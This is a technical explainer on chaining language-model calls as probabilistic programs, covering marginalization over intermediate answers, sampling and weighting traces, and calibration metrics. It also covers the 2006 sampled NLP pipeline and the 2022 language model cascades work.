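# Chained language model calls as probabilistic programs over uncertain intermediate answers

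## Chains of model calls and the intermediate answers they commit to

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and draws one of them. A single request to it is a call. Many applications need several calls to answer one question. An early call finds a fact or drafts a plan, and later calls build on its output. Developers refer to these sequences as chains, pipelines or flows, or as agents if the calls also operate other software. The root answer is the answer to the original question, which the chain produces after dealing with all the sub-questions. A sub-answer is the output of an intermediate step that later steps depend on.

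Most chains pass exactly one sub-answer from each step to the next. This commits them to a single candidate and discards the alternatives, along with any record of how close those alternatives came to being chosen. Since the mid-2000s, some researchers have instead treated the sub-answers as random variables. Their programs draw many candidates, weight them by the available evidence and return a distribution over root answers. This takes more computation, but the root answer may be right more often, and the probability attached to it may be reliable. These two benefits need to be measured separately.

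### Reasons for splitting a question

To answer where a film's director was born, a program can first identify the director and then find that person's birthplace. Researchers call such questions multi-hop. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced a widely used collection of them, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question comes with the path of facts that leads to its answer, so researchers can score the steps as well as the result.

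Small steps are easier for a model. When one call has to produce a hundred actions, the model's input for the last action includes the text of the first ninety-nine, and reliability tends to fall as the input grows. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate call, which received only what that move required. They completed a version with twenty disks, just over a million moves, without a mistake.

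Small steps are also easier for people to check. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) built programs that answer questions about scientific papers. They ran each program on test papers, searched the record of calls for the step that failed, and repaired that step, often by splitting it further. Accuracy on held-out papers rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research. The developers also changed prompts and added context, so the gains came from splitting and repair together. The same paper cites Press and colleagues, who found that when a model could correctly answer every part of a question, it still got the whole question wrong about 40% of the time. Asking for the parts explicitly narrowed that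 gap.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that some sub-questions will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They think splitting a question is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. But they regard recombining uncertain, mutually dependent sub-answers as an unsolved problem for current methods of supervising AI systems.

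A longer chain has more steps that can fail. If every step must be right and each is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a chain of five steps is free of errors with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At 0.99 per step, the probability for a chain of a hundred steps is about 0.37. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this decline by drawing several answers for each move until one led the others by a fixed number of votes. Their method assumes that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. That is reasonable for a move in a puzzle with known rules, but it may well be false for the name of an obscure film's director, in which case more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

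### What a single sub-answer leaves out

In *CheckRLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a real case that closely resembles the birthplace question. They asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B when the director of *Slap Her... She's French* was born. The director is Melanie Mayron, born on October 20, 1952. In its written reasoning, the model proposed Jim Abrahams, then Mel Brooks, returned to Abrahams but said it was not completely sure, considered the Zucker brothers, and settled on Abrahams. Its final answer gave Abrahams's date of birth, February 25, 1940, without any of the hesitation in its reasoning.

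When a program chains separate model calls, later calls often can't see how uncertain the earlier ones were. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain in which one model call extracted figures from company filings, a second computed ratios, a third wrote a report and a fourth reviewed it. Each later call received only the previous call's text, with no confidence scores and no access to the filings. The experimenters altered 346 figures after the first step. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the source documents, flagged 72.0% of the false figures at that point but only 50.9% after the review. By then, for example, the chain had turned a wrong cost figure into a growth rate and then into a sentence about supply chains.

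A second experiment checked false figures against reference data at every handover, and 16.2% of them survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% when the only check came at the end. The comparison somewhat favors the early checks, because they passed corrections on to the next step, whereas the final check could only flag errors. Still, it suggests that the damage happens early. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) supports this, reporting that most unrecoverable failures began with a flawed plan in the first step. As the planner, GPT-4o introduced an error in 28.62% of cases on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and in 40.49% on the harder AgiEval.

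Better confidence scores at each step would not be enough to solve this, because a step may produce an excellent estimate that the next step never receives. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between uncertainty estimation (how a program obtains a figure for uncertainty), calibration (whether the figure matches the outcomes) and propagation (what happens to the figure as it moves between components).

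### Committing and marginalizing in the director example

Suppose we ask a model many times who directed a certain film, and it names D1 in 40% of its replies, D2 in 35% and D3 in 25%. When we ask where each director was born, it answers France with probability 0.9 for D1, 0.1 for D2 and 0.2 for D3, and Italy otherwise.

A program that commits to one intermediate answer takes the most frequent director, D1, and queries the model for D1's birthplace. It returns France with an apparent confidence of 0.9. That confidence is correct for the second sub-question, which takes D1 as given. It is far too high for the root answer, because it ignores the 60% chance that the director is someone else.

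Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, set out the probability model that keeps this information. Write q for the question, z for the sub-answer and a for the root answer. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of sub-answer and root answer, is the product of the two steps:

p(z, a | q) = p(z | q) × p(a | z, q)

The sub-answer z is a latent variable, i.e., a quantity in the model that nobody observes. To obtain the probability of a root answer, one adds up the joint probability over every sub-answer that could have led to it:

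p(a | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) × p(a | z, q)

This sum is the marginal distribution of a, and computing it is marginalizing. For the film it takes six multiplications.

| Director | Probability of director | Probability of France, given director | Director and France | Director and Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.040 |
| D2 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.315 |
| D3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
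| Total | 1.00 | | 0.445 | 0.555 |

Marginalizing therefore returns Italy, with probability 0.555, over France, with 0.445. Italy is the more probable answer given either of the two less likely directors, and together those directors are more probable than D1. A search for the most probable complete path would also have returned France, since the best single path is D1 and France, at 0.360.

With three directors, the sum is easy to compute. When z is a paragraph of reasoning, its possible values are all the strings a model can write, which are too many to sum over. Dohan and colleagues observe that the most common workaround is to find one highly probable z and use it in place of the whole sum. Committing to one intermediate answer is therefore a crude approximation to marginalizing. It does little harm when one sub-answer holds nearly all the probability, or when all the plausible sub-answers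 lead to the same root answer. Neither condition holds in the director example.

### Sampling traces and weighting them

The usual alternative to adding up every possibility is to sample, which means letting each model call return one output at random according to the model's probabilities. A trace is one complete run of the chain with all its sampled sub-answers, such as "D2, then Italy". If a program runs a thousand traces for the film, about 555 of them should end in Italy. The fraction of traces that end in a given root answer is that answer's vote share, which here directly estimates its marginal probability.

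So far the program has used only the model's own initial answers, but other evidence is often available, such as a search result, a rule that the output must obey, or a grade from a second model. A factor is a score that raises or lowers the weight of a trace based on such evidence. *PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language built on sampling and factoring. It distinguishes soft factors, which shift the weight by degrees, from hard factors, which reduce it to zero, for instance when a piece of code fails a test. The posterior is the distribution over traces or root answers after the factors have adjusted the weights.

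Add a checker to the example. It looks up the film and accepts D1 with probability 0.8, and D2 and D3 with probability 0.3 each. Of a thousand traces, 400 name D1 and the checker lets 320 of them through. It also lets through 105 of the 350 that name D2 and 75 of the 250 that name D3. Among the 500 survivors the shares of the three directors are 0.64, 0.21 and 0.15, and the probability of France is

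0.64 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.627

France is again the most probable answer. The program that committed to an intermediate answer also returned France, but with probability 0.9 and no evidence from a checker to support that choice.

Throwing away half of the traces is wasteful, so importance sampling keeps them all. The program runs complete traces independently, multiplies the factors along each one to get its weight, and divides by the total weight. Suppose that five traces give D1 and France twice, D2 and Italy twice, and D3 and Italy once. Italy has three of the five votes, but the weights are 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, so France has 1.6 of the total 2.5, or 0.64. This is close to the exact value of 0.627, though with so few traces that is partly luck. Importance sampling works badly when the factors favour sub-answers that the model rarely produces, because a handful of traces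 then carries almost all the weight. One response is sequential Monte Carlo, which applies the factors while the traces are still unfinished.

Weighting candidates cannot recover a correct answer that was never among them. For *Slap Her... She's French*, the reasoning that ended in the wrong date mentioned several film-makers but not Mayron. A program that had spread its probability over those candidates would have been less confident, which is an improvement, but still wrong. It needed outside information, which Xu and colleagues supplied by comparing the model's claims with retrieved documents during the reasoning. The program then replaced the wrong name with Mayron's and reached the right date.

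The root answer and its confidence depend on the factors as much as on the samples, so somebody has to justify the factors. Only the ratios between them affect the result. A checker that accepts every director with probability 0.5 changes nothing, and France overtakes Italy once the checker accepts D1 about 1.34 times as often as the other two. If the checker instead accepted D2 with probability 0.8 and the others with 0.3, France would drop to 0.318. If the program ran the original checker twice and multiplied both scores as though they were independent, France would climb to 0.768, even if the second check merely repeated the first and added no information. Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that treating research results as independent when they share a hidden assumption makes a conclusion look much safer than it is.

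In an example from *Talk to Right Specialists* (2025), the question was where the director of the film *Rough Going* was born, and the expected answer was New Hyde Park, New York. One agent named Wally Van as the director and another named Richard Rush, but neither found a birthplace. A separate evaluation step rated the first reply a partial answer and dismissed the second as irrelevant because it named the wrong director. These grades are useful evidence about the sub-answer, but they make a rough factor because they are verbal, and the modeller would have to choose a number, such as 0.8 or 0.6, for "partially addressed".

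### Root accuracy and calibration

Root accuracy is the fraction of questions for which the root answer is right. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of answers given with confidence 0.7 should be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of them reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks.

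The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N the number of all answers. Imagine a large set of questions just like the director example, without the checker, and assume that the model's probabilities are true to the facts. Each method then needs only one bin:

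- Committing: |0.445 − 0.900| = 0.455
- Marginalizing: |0.555 − 0.555| = 0

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For the same questions:

- Committing: 0.445 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.555 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.454
- Marginalizing: 0.555 × (0.555 − 1)² + 0.445 × (0.555 − 0)² = 0.247

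(The original version of the score ran from 0 to 2 and the modern one runs from 0 to 1, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

Marginalizing does better here on accuracy and on both measures, but only because of the assumption about the model's probabilities. If D1 had actually directed 90% of these films, and D2 and D3 5% each, France would be right 82.5% of the time and committing would be better on every count. Marginalizing carries the model's uncertainty through to the root answer whether or not that uncertainty is justified.

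The ECE and the Brier score can also disagree. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right. It states 0.8 on five of them, all correct, and 0.4 on the other five, of which one is correct. The gap is 0.2 in both bins, so the ECE is 0.2, and the Brier score is 0.12. If the system gives the same ten answers but states 0.6 every time, its ECE falls to 0, which is perfect, while its Brier score doubles to 0.24. Its average confidence now matches its accuracy, but a user can no longer tell which answers are more likely to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention as a weakness of the ECE that always stating the overall accuracy pushes it towards zero.

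*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives a formula, based on work by Murphy in 1973, that explains the disagreement. The Brier score equals a calibration term, minus a resolution term that grows as the system separates likely from unlikely cases, plus a term that depends only on the overall rate of right answers. For the first system this gives 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.12, and for the second 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second system's calibration term is better by 0.04, but its resolution term is worse by 0.16.

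Training can also raise a model's accuracy slightly while making its calibration worse. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on multi-hop questions by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. On six other datasets, its average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 53.9%, but its ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46 and its Brier score from 0.41 to 0.46. When the researchers added a penalty based on the Brier score to the reward, the ECE on the multi-hop questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the ordinary reward, and accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. They also measured the ordinarily trained model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its final answer, which gave an ECE of 0.36. They think this is because the model usually commits to an answer during its reasoning, so the words are nearly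 certain by the time it writes the answer out, like the 0.9 in the director example.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked the same effect during training. As Qwen3-8B learned to solve more mathematics problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of the ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They also prove that, if training doesn't reward variety, one optimal strategy is to put all the probability on a single correct line of reasoning. This is a problem for marginalizing over sub-answers. Samples from a model trained this way may agree because training has removed the alternatives, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the sub-answer is right.

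## A language-processing pipeline sampled from end to end (2006)

Before large language models, programs that interpreted text usually ran several specialised components in a fixed order. One component found the names of people and places, another worked out the grammar of each sentence, and a third used both to answer a question. Most of these pipelines committed to a single output at every stage. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) proposed sampling an output at each stage instead. To show how errors at one stage harm the next, they cite a program for semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom. Its score fell from 91.2 to 80.0 when it used automatic grammatical analyses instead of human ones.

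A grammatical analysis, or parse, is a tree that shows how the words of a sentence fit together, and many sentences have more than one plausible tree. *Monte Carlo Syntax Marginals for Exploring and Using Dependency Parses* (Keith, Blodgett and O'Connor, 2018) gives the example of a woman who saw a man with a telescope. Theparser assigned probability 0.72 to the reading in which she looked through the telescope and 0.28 to the one in which the man had it. A pipeline that keeps only the most probable parse passes on the first reading as though it were certain.

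### The pipeline as a Bayesian network

The longer of the two pipelines in the 2006 experiments recognised textual entailment. The program receives a text and a hypothesis and decides whether a reader would infer the hypothesis from the text. One text reports that Harvard researchers think coffee can help reduce the risk of diseases, and the hypothesis is that drinking coffee has health benefits. A tagger first labels the named entities. The program then groups some kinds of names into single units before a parser builds the trees, so the parser's input depends on the tagger. The last component aligns the two passages and computes a probability that the answer is yes. The entity labels and the trees are sub-answers, and the yes or no is the root answer.

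Finkel and colleagues treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a diagram of random variables in which arrows lead from each variable to those that depend on it directly. Write x for the two passages, e for the entity labels, t for the parses and y for the decision. The probability of a complete trace is the product of the stages:

p(e, t, y | x) = p(e | x) × p(t | e, x) × p(y | e, t, x)

Summing over all labellings and parses would involve far too many terms, so the program samples one set of entity labels, then a parse given those labels, then a yes-or-no answer given that parse. It repeats this many times and returns the answer with the most votes. Years later, researchers applied much the same voting method to reasoning written by language models.

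The existing components searched for the most probable output, so the researchers had to modify them to draw random outputs instead. They used a known method for the parser, whose grammar attaches a probability to each rule. The program first calculates the total probability of all the ways to build each type of phrase from each stretch of words. It then starts from the whole sentence, picks a rule and a place to split the words in proportion to these totals, and repeats this for each part until it reaches single words. The tagger works from left to right, drawing each label given the one before. In both cases the slow calculation runs only once, and further samples are quick to draw.

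The programs did not fully sample every step. The entailment program kept only the best alignment because its alignment scores had no clear interpretation as probabilities. The role-labelling program had just two stages, but it still drew each labelling from a list of the best ones for the sampled parse, so any labelling not on the list had probability zero.

### Why a few samples can settle a yes-or-no question

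A twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible binary parse trees, ignoring phrase labels, so twenty-five samples cover almost none of them. But the final vote only estimates the probability of yes, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the number of samples and the probability itself, not on the number of possible trees. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

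If exact summation gave yes a probability of 0.7, fewer than 2% of votes with 25 samples would produce a majority for no. If the probability were 0.55, about 31% of votes would go the wrong way, but these mistakes would reduce accuracy only slightly because the two answers are almost equally likely. Assuming the probabilities match actual frequencies, exact summation would be right in 55% of such cases and the vote in about 52%. Finkel and colleagues cite a general theorem from Ng and Jordan's *Convergence Rates of the Voting Gibbs Classifier* (2001). Under mild assumptions, the vote's error rate exceeds that of exact inference by a relative amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of samples.

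The theorem compares the vote with exact inference over the same components. If those components have the wrong probabilities, more samples will not correct the error. A sample large enough for the decision can also be too small to estimate the probability precisely. When yes and no are about equally likely, the vote share from 25 samples has a standard error of 0.1, and halving that takes 100 samples.

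### Samples and k-best lists

The usual improvement on committing to a single output at each stage was to pass on a list of the k most probable outputs, for example the best 50. Finkel and colleagues gave several reasons why such a list might not beat 50 random samples, even though it wastes no space on improbable candidates.

Many entries on the list may be duplicates, because the parser's grammar could produce the same tree in several ways. The 50 most probable derivations yielded only about 25 different trees on average. Even distinct trees may differ very little. Huang (2008), in *Forest Reranking*, points out that 50 trees typically represent the combinations of just five or six two-way choices, since 50 lies between 2⁵ and 2⁶. In earlier work, lists of about 30 parses omitted 41% of the correct parses.

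Samples repeat too, but how often a sample repeats indicates how probable it is. When Keith and colleagues drew 100 parses of "In Ramadi, there was a big demonstration", 98 were identical. For a more awkward sentence, about an attack on a sheikh in a wheelchair, the 100 samples contained 98 different trees. In the 2006 role-labelling experiment, the program considered about 25% more labellings with 50 samples than with a 50-best list.

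The lists get worse as pipelines get longer, because a program usually cuts the candidates back to k after every stage, and each cut discards more of the total probability. If the last of ten stages depends mainly on the first, nearly all the first stage's alternatives may be gone by the time the last stage runs. Sampling avoids this narrowing because it starts every trace afresh. Lists also cause difficulty when one component needs the outputs of several others. With n inputs and k candidates for each, the component has to try kⁿ combinations, or 125,000 for three inputs with 50 candidates each. A sampled trace contains exactly one output from each component, so there is only one combination to process per trace.

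Despite all this, k-best lists did about as well as sampling in the experiment that compared the two. The table gives the F-measure for role labelling, which combines the share of the program's labels that were right with the share of the true labels that it found. Core arguments are the main participants in an event, while the full set adds details such as time and place. The sampling figures are averages over four runs.

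| Test set | Best output only | 50-best list | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, core arguments | 78.50 | 79.24 | 79.18 |
| Penn Treebank, all arguments | 76.58 | 77.16 | 77.31 |
| Brown corpus, core arguments | 68.00 | 69.13 | 69.16 |
| Brown corpus, all arguments | 63.38 | 64.69 | 64.64 |

This was a weak test of the arguments against lists, since a pipeline of parsing followed by role labelling is too short to lose much probability and has no component with several inputs. The researchers did not report a k-best run for the entailment pipeline. Their results therefore support keeping alternatives but give no accuracy-based reason to prefer samples to lists. The practical case for sampling was stronger, because samples were easier to program and took less computation.

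### Gains in accuracy

Sampling improved role labelling by about 0.7 points on the Penn Treebank and by 1.16 to 1.26 points on the Brown corpus. The researchers had trained the parser on the Penn Treebank, so its first choice was probably wrong more often on the Brown sentences, and keeping alternatives would therefore help more there. They considered a gain of over one point quite large because the top four systems in a 2005 competition had finished within one point of each other on the Brown sentences.

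For entailment, the program drew 25 samples per question, and the researchers averaged the results of seven repetitions. Accuracy rose from 59.13% to 60.88%. The test set had 800 pairs of passages, half of them with the answer yes, so the improvement is about 14 more correct answers. Averaging over repetitions reduces the randomness from sampling but not the uncertainty from having only 800 questions. The standard error of an accuracy near 60% on that many questions is about 1.7 points, and the paper reports no significance test, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence on its own.

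Keith and colleagues later found a larger gain with a different parser. Their task was to assign roles to phrases already known to be arguments of the verb, and accuracy rose from 49.6% with one parse to 52.9% with 100 sampled parses. They also showed that this kind of improvement comes from adding up the evidence for each grammatical link across many trees, not from finding a better tree. The parser's ordinary output had 80.8% of its links right, and the most frequent tree among the samples had 80.7%. Choosing the most frequent link for each word separately gave 81.4%.

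Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, passed on the probabilities themselves. A component in such a pipeline scores each possible output from a list of features, such as whether the previous word is a noun. Ordinarily a feature of this kind counts as 1 or 0, depending on the tagger's best guess. In Bunescu's method it counts as 0.8 if the tagger gives that reading a probability of 0.8. In symbols, with z for the earlier annotations and φ for the features, the later component uses

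ψ(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) × φ(x, y, z)

In principle, this computes exactly the averages that Finkel and colleagues estimated. Later components can also learn from the probabilities during training, whereas the 2006 method used them only at test time. But the exact calculation was too slow, so Bunescu treated neighbouring tags as largely independent.

Parsing accuracy rose only from 88.51% to 88.70% in a pipeline whose tagger was already 96.25% accurate. For finding mentions of people from features of the parse tree, where the earlier stage made more errors, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 74.38 to 76.78. This second experiment used only features from the single best annotation, weighted by their probabilities. Because the program had discarded the alternatives, the gain must have come from weighting the features it kept by how likely they were to be correct.

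### Ranking and calibration

The entailment experiment also measured average precision, which rose from 59.91% to 61.99%. This metric ranks the questions by the program's confidence that the answer is yes, with the most confident first. At each question where yes is correct, one takes the fraction of the program's judgements that have been right so far. Average precision is the mean of these fractions, so it is high if the program is right about the questions near the top of the list.

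Finkel and colleagues describe average precision as a test of how well calibrated a system is, but it uses the confidences only to rank the answers. A program that changed its confidences from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 would keep the same average precision, however often it was wrong. The 2006 experiments show that the vote shares were somewhat better at separating likely from unlikely answers, but they did not measure whether answers with a share of 0.8 were correct 80% of the time.

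Calibration also matters inside the pipeline. In *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) note that an overconfident component puts too much probability on its first choice, so the samples contain too few alternatives. They tested two part-of-speech taggers with the same accuracy, about 88.7%, and found one very underconfident and the other overconfident. The overconfident one was a conditional random field, the type of model Finkel and colleagues used to tag named entities. Keith and colleagues found their sampled parses slightly overconfident too. Grammatical links with probabilities averaging about 60% were right 52.8% of the time, and the errors were worse for longer chains of links.

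Nguyen and O'Connor also used sampling to show uncertainty to a reader. Their program counted *New York Times* articles that described a country as carrying out an attack. To do this, it had to decide which phrases referred to the same person or group. They sampled 100 sets of these decisions for each of 193,403 articles. In the best single set, the newspaper appeared to have covered one side's attacks more than the other's in the 1999 conflict between NATO and Yugoslavia. Across the samples, however, the ranges for the two sides overlapped heavily, so the results could not support that conclusion.

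### One-way influence

Information in the 2006 pipeline travels only forwards. If a sampled parse leaves the role labeller with no sensible way to assign the roles, that is good evidence against the parse. The program still gives the trace the same weight as any other, because it has no equivalent of the checker in the director example. Finkel and colleagues suggested replacing the Bayesian network with an undirected model in which neighbouring stages influence each other, but warned that such a model would be hard to build. They also wanted to use particle filtering within the role labeller to reweight partial results with a better model, but ran out of time. Methods that steer language models by weighting earlier steps with later evidence use the same idea.

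Other researchers soon tried to send information from later stages back to earlier ones. *Pipeline Iteration* (Hollingshead and Roark, 2007) improved a parser by running its pipeline again with constraints taken from the output of later stages. *Joint Parsing and Named Entity Recognition* (Finkel and Manning, 2009) built a single model that chose the parse and the entity labels together. Across six collections of news text, this model improved parsing by up to 1.36 points and entity recognition by up to 9.0. Combining parsing and role labelling in one model proved much harder. In a 2008 competition designed around that combination, the best systems kept the two tasks separate and beat those that tried to learn them jointly.

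## Language model cascades (2022)

The 2006 pipeline sampled its intermediate outputs, but later evidence could not change the weight of an earlier output. Each component needed its own training data and produced its own kind of output. By 2022 a single large language model could attempt almost any step of such a pipeline, with text as both input and output. Dohan and colleagues proposed treating a chain of calls to such a model as one probabilistic program, which they named a language model cascade.

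A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also sample and observe variables. Observing a variable means fixing it to a known value and updating the probabilities of the others. Languages for writing such programs already existed, mostly for numbers. In a cascade, the variables are strings of text, and the language model supplies their probabilities. The proposal appeared as a position paper at a workshop, so most of it argues for a way of describing existing methods.

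### Questions, thoughts and answers

The basic example describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If "~" means "draw at random from", the program is:

- thought ~ model(question)
- answer ~ model(question, thought)

The thought is a latent variable, like the director in the film example. Running the program from top to bottom, which is called forward sampling, produces one trace.

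The same program can serve several purposes, because the user chooses which variables to observe. Supplying only the question gives a distribution over thoughts and answers, while also supplying the correct answer gives a distribution over the thoughts that could lead from the question to that answer. Dohan and colleagues use the second case to interpret STaR, a method for training models on their own reasoning, as a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in missing values and refitting the model.

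This notation also shows that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting uses a single thought ẑ, replacing the marginal sum over thoughts with one term, p(a | ẑ, q), as if ẑ had probability 1. Its actual probability may be tiny. If ẑ has 100 words and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9, the whole thought has a probability of about 0.00003. The other thoughts may nearly all be paraphrases that end in the same answer, but generating only one thought isn't enough to determine whether they are.

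### Selection-inference

A cascade can contain loops, so the number of variables may differ from one run to the next. Dohan and colleagues illustrate this with *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), which splits each step of reasoning into two calls. The first selects a few facts from a list, and the second infers a new fact from them. The program adds the new fact to the list and repeats the two calls.

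In one example, the question is what colour Greg is. The list includes the facts that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white. The program first selects the two facts about Brian and infers that lions are often white. It then combines this with the fact about Greg and concludes that Greg is white. The inference call isn't given the question, so it can't skip the reasoning and guess the answer.

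On ten sets of logic problems, a model with seven billion parameters averaged 58.75% with this method, 41.32% with chain-of-thought prompting and 2.94% when it answered directly. Comparison with the last figure exaggerates the benefit, because the answer had to match the expected string exactly. When the same model chose from a list of possible answers, an easier test, it scored 57.31% without any written reasoning.

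At each selection step in the original program, the model scores every available fact and the program takes the one with the highest score. Creswell and colleagues suggest that if the list mentioned both a white lion and a green one, a reader could inspect the trace to see which lion the program had used. In the cascade version, the selection is a random variable, so some traces would use the white lion and others the green one, and a reader could see the conflict in the vote shares. Dohan and colleagues wrote out this program but reported no results for it.

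The program in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) did keep several traces. It uses beam search, sampling several candidate steps for each unfinished trace, scoring them with a model trained to identify correct next steps, and continuing only with the best few. Beam search looks for one good trace and does not add up the probability of each answer, so it can fail in the same way as the search for the best single path in the film example. The program also returns "Unknown" if it reaches no answer within a fixed number of steps. With those questions excluded, accuracy was nearly perfect on logic problems, and 87.5% and 83.7% on two versions of a set of science questions. The "Unknown" results therefore identified some of the questions the program was likely to get wrong, although it gave no probability for the others.

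The separation between the two calls depends on how developers implement them. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes saving time by storing the numbers a model computes while reading a message and reusing them in later calls. These stored encodings can carry information about earlier messages that is not in the text. A later call then depends on more than its stated inputs, so the probability model has to treat each variable as encoded text instead of plain text. In a selection-inference program built this way, the encoding of the selected facts could leak the question to the inference call.

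### Conditioning on a verifier

A verifier is a model that judges whether reasoning is valid. Earlier researchers had trained verifiers to filter solutions to mathematics problems. In a cascade, the verdict is another random variable, and the program conditions on its value being "valid". The program can also condition on a sentence, by computing how likely a model is to write "The reasoning and solution are correct" given a solution and using that probability as a factor.

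For reasoning in N steps, write z₁ to z_N for the steps and v_t = 1 for the event that the verifier judges step t valid. The distribution over root answers, given that every step has passed, is

p(a | q, v₁ = … = v_N = 1) ∝ Σ_z [ Π_t p(z_t | z₁…z_{t−1}, q) × p(v_t = 1 | z₁…z_t, q) ] × p(a | z₁…z_N, q)

- p(z_t | z₁…z_{t−1}, q) is the probability that the model writes step t, given the question and the steps before it.
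- p(v_t = 1 | z₁…z_t, q) is the probability that the verifier passes step t after reading the question and all the steps so far. This is the factor for that step.
- Π_t multiplies these two probabilities over all N steps.
- p(a | z₁…z_N, q) is the probability of the root answer given the complete reasoning.
- Σ_z adds up the results for every possible sequence of steps.
- The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To obtain probabilities, one divides by the total for all root answers, which is the chance that a trace passes every check.

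The film example with the checker is the case N = 1. The raw totals are 0.3135 for France and 0.1865 for Italy, which add up to 0.5. Dividing France's total by 0.5 gives the 0.627 found earlier.

The formula conditions on the verifier's approval, which is weaker than conditioning on the steps being valid. If the verifier tends to approve a certain kind of mistake, traces with that mistake gain weight. This version does not check the final move from the reasoning to the root answer.

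*Checking reasoning steps*, a chapter in a tutorial by the research group Ought, gives an example of checking a solution step by step. The problem is to share four batches of two dozen cookies among 16 people, who get six each. Given a correct four-step solution, a model put the probabilities that the steps were correct at 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.18. The same model gave the answer a 0.07 probability of being correct when shown only the number six, and 0.32 when it evaluated the whole solution at once. The chapter leaves readers to work out how anyone can become confident in an answer if each further check lowers the product.

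The verifier formula partly solves this by treating 0.18 as a weight to compare with the weights of other traces. Suppose the only alternative is a faulty solution that ends in twelve cookies each and has a weight of 0.02. If the model writes the two solutions equally often, the posterior probability of six is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02), or 0.9. But the formula assumes that all traces have the same number of steps. If every step passes with probability 0.9, a four-step solution has a weight of 0.66 and an eight-step solution has a weight of 0.43, so the longer solution gets a lower weight just because it spells out more of its reasoning.

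Dohan and colleagues also suggest a simpler use of a verifier, drawing several samples and returning the answer with the highest score. This answer can differ from the most probable one under the posterior. If one sample ends in answer A with a score of 0.9 and nine end in answer B with scores of 0.6 each, the method returns A. Summing the scores as weights gives B 5.4 of the total 6.3, or a probability of 0.86.

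### The Twenty Questions experiment

The paper's only experiment used the game Twenty Questions. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, played both sides. As Alice, it knew a concept and answered questions about it. As Bob, it tried to guess the concept within ten questions instead of the usual twenty. The researchers ran 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts by forward sampling. The program rejected a conversation if Bob wrote something other than a question or ran out of turns, and counted it as a success if one of Bob's questions contained the concept.

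The paper reports that the model solved 29% of the tasks. Its appendix lists 11 solved concepts out of 40, or 27.5%, including "apple", "cow" and "shoes". The failures include "television", "jealousy" and "phase transition". The paper does not state how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved. If one was enough, a concept that Bob had only a 5% chance of guessing in each conversation would still have a 92% chance of counting. The test for success was also lenient, since Bob got credit for "love" by asking whether the concept was "an abstract concept such as love or happiness".

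One failed conversation shows how a wrong sub-answer can misdirect later steps. The concept was "television", and Alice answered yes when Bob asked whether it was a game. Bob then asked about boards, Monopoly, cards and money until the turns ran out. A verifier on Alice's replies could have lowered this trace's weight as soon as she made the mistake, but the program checked only Bob's questions and the final outcome.

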